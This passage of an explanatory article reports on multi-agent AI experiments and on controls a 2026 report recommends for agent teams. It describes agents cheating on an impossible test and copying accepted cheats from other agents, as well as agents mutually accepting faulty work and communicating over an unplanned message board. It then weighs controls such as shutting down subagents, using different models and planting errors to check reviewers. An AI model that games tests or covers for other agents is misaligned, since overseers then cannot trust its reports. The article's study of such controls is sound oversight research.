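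The results also depend on the model. Experiments 1 to 14, which include the networks and the reviewer, used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found more copying by an earlier Claude model than by GPT-5.5, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

A laboratory task like this can't show how often agents in real companies start to cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave agents a test that no honest program could pass. Cahyono's agents also faced an impossible rule. Real projects do contain faulty tests, but agents can usually succeed honestly at most of their work. A note admitting that Vaid's test was faulty reduced copying, though much more with some models than with others. Copying fell from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95%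 to 81% with Luna.

Designers may not know every way agents can influence each other. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents used a message board that nobody had planned for them.

### Controls for teams run by one organisation

The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues classifies systems by who governs the agents. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can change any agent, permission or connection by itself. The report lists controls for such systems but doesn't prescribe any, because the right choice depends on the possible harm and the cost. Other researchers have tested some of these controls, or similar ones, in experiments.

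| Recommended control | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow an agent's authority when it takes on a delegated task | EAIR's delegated questions | No disclosures in 20 runs |
| Check facts against an outside source | EAIR's outage reports, with required evidence | No false blame in 20 runs |
| Check the whole team's result, not just each part | EAIR's central payment check | Limit held in 20 runs |
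| Use different models | Cahyono's replacement of one agent with another model, reward continues | Mutual acceptance returned in 69 of 90 runs |
| Use fixed forms for handoffs | EAIR's tentative discount | A fixed form often introduced the error |

The evidence for using different models is the weakest. Two different models may miss the same mistake, as two copies of one model may well do. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents in the AI Village also came from several companies.

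Fixed forms are one of the report's main recommendations, and they make missing information easier to notice. For example, a travel-booking agent that receives an empty "departure airport" field can ask for the airport instead of guessing. But a form can force an agent to record something false. In EAIR's discount test, a manager had said only that an 18% discount seemed reasonable, and the committee that could approve it had not seen the request. The customer database had four possible statuses, and none meant that a manager had found the discount reasonable but nobody had decided on it. The wrong status first appeared in the database in 41 of 150 runs. Adding four more fields to the form didn't help. The final email was wrong in 12 of 30 runs with the longer form and 9 of 30 with the original, a difference that could be due to chance. A form needs an option for "nobody has decided", and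 the approval should come from the committee's own record.

The report also recommends controls that had no comparable test in these studies. An organisation should be able to trace each action to a particular agent and to a person responsible for it. Shutting down an orchestrator should also shut down its subagents, and a time limit should stop any that keep running. For human approval, the report suggests limiting how many cases each reviewer handles and planting known errors to see how many they catch. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that such a test can reveal a serious weakness.

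The report also advises organisations to test the whole team, because agents that are safe separately can fail when they work together. It suggests starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and deliberately causing faults, such as a corrupted message or a subagent that doesn't respond. Testing takes much more work as the team grows, because the number of possible interactions rises quickly and each test needs repeating. But even the simple test of making one subagent return nothing would expose the silently dropped report in Anthropic's example security audit.
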